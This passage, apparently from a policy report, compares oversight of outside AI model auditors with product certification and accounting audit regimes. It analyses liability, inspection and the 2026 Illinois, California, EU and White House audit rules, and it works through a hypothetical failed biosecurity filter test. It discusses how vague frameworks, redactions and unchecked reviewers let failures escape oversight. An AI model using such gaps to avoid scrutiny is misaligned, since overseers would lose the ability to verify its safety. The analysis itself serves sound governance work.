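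Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but that it had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read business records. It had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that something might be wrong. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. Three years later, in a health insurer's case against the same certifier, that court accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients, and returned the case to a lower court.

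French courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability. A court in Toulon found against the certifier in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the highest court quashed the reversal in 2018. In 2021, more than a decade after the fraud was discovered, a Paris appeal court held the certifier negligent for the later years of the fraud.

The German outcome depended largely on what the rules required the certifier to inspect. A reviewer of M who followed a weak protocol might be equally safe from a claim. For a claim to be possible, the protocol would have to require checks such as comparing the tested model with the developer's training and deployment logs.

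### The Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed about 270 people. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified the dam as stable four months earlier. ECCHR, a campaign group, says in *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) that the subsidiary certified the dam despite documented signs of structural problems. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* describes the more specific allegation that the engineers adopted a new and faulty calculation method when they should have refused to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and, according to Claims Journal (2021), believes its Brazilian division and the mine's owner, Vale, complied with the laws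 and standards of the time.

Victims have been suing TÜV SÜD in Munich since 2019. Around 1,400 claimants want about €600 million, according to *Brumadinho case moves forward*, a statement by their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead. The court spent three days on the case in May 2026 and announced that it would hear technical experts and witnesses. More than seven years after the collapse, it still hadn't decided whether the company was liable. In Brazil, a criminal trial of employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD opened in February 2026, and prosecutors in Munich expected to finish their investigation by early 2027.

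The dam collapse at Brumadinho was obvious and investigators could read the engineers' calculations, yet the victims still have no ruling. The threat of paying damages in ten years only weakly deters a reviewer who needs next year's contract. That is a reason to have someone examine reviewers' work before a disaster.

### Licences, files and peer review

A state board can discipline accountants even if nobody sues, including by revoking the licence they need to sign audit opinions. New York's education department, which licenses accountants, explains that state law treats audits and similar services as work that "require[s] the independence of licensees" (NYSED, 2026). Ethics rules prohibit an auditor from owning shares in the client or taking a fee that depends on the result.

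Auditors must also keep working papers, which record what they tested, what they found and why they reached their conclusion. For audits of American public companies, the papers must be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to follow, and the firm must keep them for seven years. Without such a record, an inspector can't tell a reviewer who made a reasonable mistake from one who never did the work.

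According to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), firms in its peer review programme have another firm review their practice every three years. Peer reviewers can be too lenient or look at the wrong files. Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a clean report around the time Enron collapsed.

Allegations made in 2026 against Delve, a company that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar certifications, were a new test of peer review. According to Sherry's article for Inc. magazine, *The Delve Scandal*, an anonymous writer claimed in a March post that Delve fabricated evidence of controls and used firms that approved reports without proper checks. The writer said that hundreds of leaked SOC 2 reports contained identical language. Delve disputes the allegations, saying that overlap is normal because clients start from standard templates, and that the audit firms are independent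 and accredited. No court has ruled on the claims, and some observers have suspected a competitor of writing the post. One former client, Wispr Flow, did report gaps between its policies and its practice after an internal audit.

Whatever the truth about Delve, customers normally see only their own suppliers' SOC 2 reports, so nobody outside could have noticed hundreds of identical ones until they leaked. Peer reviewers can compare reports confidentially. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA told them in May 2026 that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When they suspect a problem, they may now pull about five engagements by different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. An inspector of AI reviewers could likewise compare their statements about different models, without needing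 to know whether any of the models was dangerous.

### Inspection by the PCAOB

After Enron, Congress stopped relying on accountants to police each other's audits of public companies. In 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors read a selection of each firm's audit files. The Board inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years. It publishes a report on each inspection without naming the audited companies. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then, as it did with parts of two reports in September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026).

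The most watched figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed without enough evidence. The table gives the rates that Ho and Flook (2026) collected from the reports of August 2026 and the two years before, in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
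| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Auditors in smaller parts of the market do worse. Inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits that they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so the rates don't describe all audits. A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the accounts were right. It doesn't mean that they were wrong, as *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out. Even so, inspectors found deficiencies in a quarter of the Big Four's selected audits in 2023, although the auditors were licensed and expected an inspection. AI reviewers work with newer methods and expect no inspection, so it would be surprising if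 they did better.

The recent improvement may be partly an illusion. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the chance that luck explains EY's fall from 28% to 5% at about one in 6,000. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post questions this explanation because the SEC had replaced all but one of the Board's members and cut its budget. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms had persuaded the Board to drop findings, though the post describes this as speculation. Inspection strengthens an attestation only while the inspected firms can't influence the inspector. The law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret, so readers of the inspection results face the same difficulty as readers of the statement about M.

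### What AI reviewers risk

METR and the other organisations that have reviewed Anthropic and OpenAI needed no licence, and no equivalent of the PCAOB inspects their work afterwards. A reviewer who signed a reckless statement about M could go on to sign others. The public would learn that the first was reckless only if the developer, a colleague or a later event revealed it.

An accounting firm that signed the same statement under its profession's standards would face ethics rules, peer review and possible discipline. That is a reason to involve accountants, but this oversight would be limited. PCAOB inspections cover audits of public companies and brokers, not a report on M, and few peer reviewers could judge whether a virology test was hard enough.

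A reviewer can also disclaim most of the liability. In 2002, a Scottish court held in a case against the audit firm Bannerman Johnstone Maclay that an auditor might owe a duty to a bank it knew would read the accounts. British auditors then began adding a paragraph that denies responsibility to anyone except the shareholders as a body. An AI reviewer could add a similar paragraph, and would then be inviting the public to trust its conclusion while denying that it owed them any care in reaching it. Such a disclaimer doesn't normally protect a signer who lied.

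Secrecy also protects the reviewer. Suppose a careless marker wrongly failed ten of M's answers, which kept M below the cutoff. Someone suing over it would have to know that the criminal used M, that the marking was wrong, and that correct marking would have changed the result. All the proof is in confidential files. American courts generally expect investors who allege fraud to set out specific facts before they can demand a firm's documents, and Skadden notes that plaintiffs increasingly rely on outside experts and short-sellers' reports for those facts. But outsiders can't study M's answers the way short-sellers can study a company's public accounts. If the test used classified material, a government might keep the files out of court.

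Inspectors with security clearance could read those files and publish the results without the details, as the PCAOB publishes its findings without naming the companies audited. But AI reviewers complete few reviews, so the published rates of inadequate work would be imprecise. If a reviewer did inadequate work in 30% of its reviews, an inspector who read four of them would still have a 24% chance of finding nothing wrong. Because there are so few reviews, the inspector could read every file, or repeat some of the tests as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

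### Whether liability would drive reviewers away

The main objection to heavier liability is that the best AI reviewers are small non-profits. If a single review carried a 1% chance of a $100 million judgment, insuring it would cost at least $1 million, more than the estimated price of a basic AI audit. METR would probably stop signing statements, much as TÜV SÜD stopped offering dam inspections, and the work would go to large consulting companies that can absorb a lawsuit and do more business with developers. Reviewers who stayed could protect themselves with wording so cautious that readers would learn almost nothing about M. The Lords made much the same point about ship surveyors.

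A cap on damages partly solves this problem. German law limits what an auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million per audit, and lifts the limit for gross negligence. With a cap of $10 million, the insurance in the example would cost about $100,000. But a cap also lowers $L$. At a 10% chance of discovery and a 50% chance of a penalty, the expected loss from a false statement about M would be $500,000, well below the $2 million gain. A capped system therefore needs inspection to raise the chance of discovery. It also leaves victims without full compensation unless the developer, who built M and profits from it, remains liable for the rest.

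Insurance could improve reviews, since an insurer that expects to pay for mistakes will ask how the reviewer tests models and may refuse to cover poor methods. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are almost none in this field. An insurer might therefore charge every reviewer the same high premium, which would penalise the careful ones.

A safe harbour would protect a reviewer from liability for an honest mistake if it had followed a published standard, disclosed the limits of its access, and kept files that an inspector could read. The reviewer would lose that protection if it signed something it knew to be false or ignored signs that the developer was hiding evidence. This arrangement suits AI evaluation, where a careful reviewer can easily be wrong about M because the methods are immature. The value of the safe harbour depends on how demanding the standard is. If it were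 as undemanding as the rules TÜV Rheinland had to follow at PIP, a reviewer could announce every visit, never open the logs, and still be protected.

The protection should cover alarming conclusions as well as reassuring ones. A developer that loses sales because a reviewer wrongly finds M above T would know at once and could afford to sue, while a stranger harmed after a reviewer wrongly finds M below T may never find grounds to. Without protection for alarming conclusions, liability would give reviewers one more reason to find that M is safe.

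## What laws and agreements require of outside AI auditors

METR and the other outsiders who have examined Anthropic and OpenAI needed an invitation from the companies. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California passed two laws about AI auditors in September, and later that month six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The European Union has had a voluntary code of practice on outside evaluation since 2025.

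The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is usually called SB 315. Of the two California laws, SB 813 lets the state designate expert reviewers (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has the text), and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)).

| Question | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
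|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a review? | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Companies that sign, with exceptions | Six signatories, by promise |
| Who may review? | A competent third party with no financial interest | Registered auditors, from 2029 | Qualified independent evaluators | An "independent" auditor or evaluator |
| What may the reviewer see? | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access | Adequate access, information and time | Unspecified |
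| What must be public? | A summary and a redacted report | Details of the auditors, but no audit reports | A summary of the developer's own report, where needed | Nothing |
| What may be cut? | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | The same, from designated reviewers' annual reports | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Unspecified |
| Who gets the full report? | The developer | The developer | The EU's AI Office, subject to confidentiality | A committee of the company's board |
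| What does a false statement cost? | Up to $3 million for the developer | Removal of the auditor from the register | Possible fines for the developer under the AI Act | Nothing under the Accord |

### What an Illinois auditor checks

SB 315 covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the law's main section, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk tests in a report on each new model.

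Developers still write their own thresholds, so an auditor could find full compliance with a developer's framework without judging whether M could help a novice make a weapon. But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer announced that M was below T when its own records showed that M was above it, the auditor would have strong grounds to report a violation.

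The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have "a financial interest in the other party". The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether the joint business group that Anthropic runs with Accenture would disqualify Accenture. AB 1405 also covers business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

Auditors are entitled to the materials they reasonably need, including the full version of anything the developer published with redactions. SB 315 doesn't mention running the model. An auditor could argue that testing M is necessary, and the developer could reply that a compliance audit needs only records. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions prevent leaks but could leave the auditor with few working papers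 to show that it did the job properly.

The lead auditor signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations, the company's internal controls, the methods used, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The law doesn't specify whether the auditor must provide reasonable or limited assurance, so two auditors could sign similar reports after doing very different amounts of work.

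### Who reads the Illinois report

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The state attorney general and the emergency management agency can request access to the report, but they get the same copy "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from public-records requests, so the legislators may have expected officials to obtain some by other means, such as a lawsuit. The auditor, whom the developer chose, may be the only outsider who reads everything.

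The next year's audit is a partial check on redactions. The redaction rules are in the section that auditors examine, and auditors can see the unredacted versions of published documents. The 2029 auditor could therefore report that the developer had cut too much from the 2028 report. This would work better if the developer had changed auditors in between.

Under SB 315, a developer that skips its audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit (AAL-2) would cost $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it paid in fines. The law has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, so any liability would have to come from other laws.

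### California's register and designated reviewers

From January 1, 2029, California's AB 1405 bars unregistered people from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit". To register, an auditor submits its certifications, the California laws it audits under, the standards it uses and a description of up to 500 words. The auditor doesn't have to pass an examination, and the state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

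Auditors must disclose in their reports any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, and keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years. They can't review their own work. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not stop employees from reporting it or punish those who do. After an investigation, the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the rules on reports and independence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

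Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could join the developer the day after the audit ends.

A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who tests whether M can help a novice probably isn't doing a covered audit and may not have to register.

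SB 813 concerns more specialised reviewers, which it calls independent verification organizations. California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them by January 1, 2028. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency must have procedures for suspending organizations that misrepresent information in audit reports, keep poor records or have cybersecurity lapses. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, an earlier version would also have treated an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit. The final definition leaves that out.

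No developer has to hire one of these organizations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary, flexible framework. The bill could help audited developers in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The developer of M could show the court a clean audit, but the victim could still argue that the developer had been careless.

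### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the amended RAISE Act and an earlier California law, and lists the audit among the features Illinois added. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the older laws as requiring developers to assess and disclose their own risks. A developer could therefore comply with New York's law without anyone outside the company checking its claims about M.

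The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further for companies that sign its safety chapter. They commit to having qualified independent evaluators test any of their models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk, in addition to testing those models themselves. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Few organisations can test whether a model could help someone with biological weapons, so companies might use the second exception often. They would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

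The Code gives some protection to evaluators with secret questions by forbidding developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. The EU's AI Office receives the developer's report on the model, with the evaluators' reports attached where confidentiality allows. European officials could therefore learn more about M than officials in Illinois could.

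### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord of September 29, 2026. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Under these, each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outsider assess whether it all works as intended, and report to an independent committee of its board.

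Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports deadlines that the White House announced on December 3. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work before there are standards for the controls they are assessing.

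Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. A signatory that falsely claimed to have passed an outside assessment might therefore face a federal case.

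### Following one failed test

Suppose in 2028 the developer's framework requires M's filters to block at least 95% of dangerous biology requests before release. In the final test, the filters block 82%. The developer releases M in February anyway and adds extra monitoring.

In Illinois, the public would first read the developer's release report, which must summarise its risk assessments and their results. If one biological safeguard had fallen short of its target, the developer could say so and redact the percentages to protect public safety, but it would break the law if it wrote that every safeguard had met its target. It wouldn't have to notify the state within 72 hours, because that duty applies to specified incidents such as deaths, not to failed tests.

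An auditor who arrived in November could read the test records and compare 82% with 95%. Releasing M broke the framework, so the auditor would probably have to report a material deviation. In January 2029, nearly a year after the release, the public might read, "We found one material deviation, concerning a safeguard against biological misuse," with a note explaining that the developer had removed the details. The attorney general would read the same text and could sue.

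If the framework had instead promised only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor might find no deviation, and the failed test might never appear in the audit report. A vague framework is therefore safer for the developer than a precise one, even though the law is meant to hold developers to their promises.

Under the Accord, if a filter failed a test, the staff who ran the test would know, and so should the internal team. The external auditor would find out if it examined that filter, and would tell the board committee, which has to make sure the company fixes the problem. This could happen within days. But the Accord doesn't require anyone to tell the public or the government, so outsiders would hear of the failure only if the company chose to disclose it or had a separate agreement that let the evaluator publish.

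### The parts of a profession that are missing

Illinois and California each create different parts of a profession like accountancy for AI auditors. Illinois requires some developers to hire an auditor but has no register of auditors, while California will have a register but does not require developers to hire anyone on it. Illinois penalises developers for breaking its rules, and California disciplines auditors.

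The two states' laws could also conflict over records. If an audit had to satisfy both, the auditor would have to keep its evidence for ten years, but the developer could forbid it to copy anything. The auditor and developer would then have to agree on a way to store the evidence at the developer's premises.

No organization will routinely inspect AI auditors' work the way the PCAOB inspects company audits. California investigates after a complaint, but hardly anyone outside the auditor and the developer sees enough of a confidential audit to complain about it.

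The laws also don't settle the criteria. SB 315 refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AB 1405 to widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Neither phrase specifies how much help to a novice is too much, or how many dangerous requests a filter may let through. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and these groups might eventually agree on some answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, arguing that its third-party audits depend on unstated prerequisites.

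The federal government has written its own framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. The White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. If the framework stays private, readers won't know what a model had to do to pass.

None of these laws or agreements provides for auditors to get security clearances. If a government institute used classified knowledge to build a test of M, the auditor would have to leave the test out of the audit or accept the institute's account of it. For dangerous material that isn't classified, Illinois law lets the developer impose security rules but sets no minimum standard for vetting the auditor's staff.

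### Objections and replies

Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of a California hearing, attributes to the Chamber of Commerce an early business objection that auditors had no objective standard to audit against. This objection is strong against any law that asked auditors to declare M safe, but weaker against SB 315, because an auditor doesn't need an agreed measure of danger to check whether a developer followed its own framework.

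Levi and colleagues raise another common business concern, that Illinois adds to a patchwork of state laws. The laws include some provisions to limit duplication. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal regime that includes equivalent audits, though the voluntary Accord is unlikely to qualify. California's agency must, where practicable, let companies reuse audits done for similar requirements.

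The White House prefers what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence. The Accord's main advantage over SB 315 is speed, since the companies promised to hire auditors a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect. But even the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

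Critics of the Accord doubt that an auditor chosen by the company, with no set method and no duty to publish, will reassure anyone. Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal in *Schellman CEO*, whose tagline is "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair and applies to Illinois too.

A critic could make the opposite complaint about California's laws, that they regulate auditors whom nobody has to hire. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, developers who need audits under laws elsewhere could hire auditors from California's register. But the register may not open until 2029, a year after Illinois developers have to start hiring auditors.
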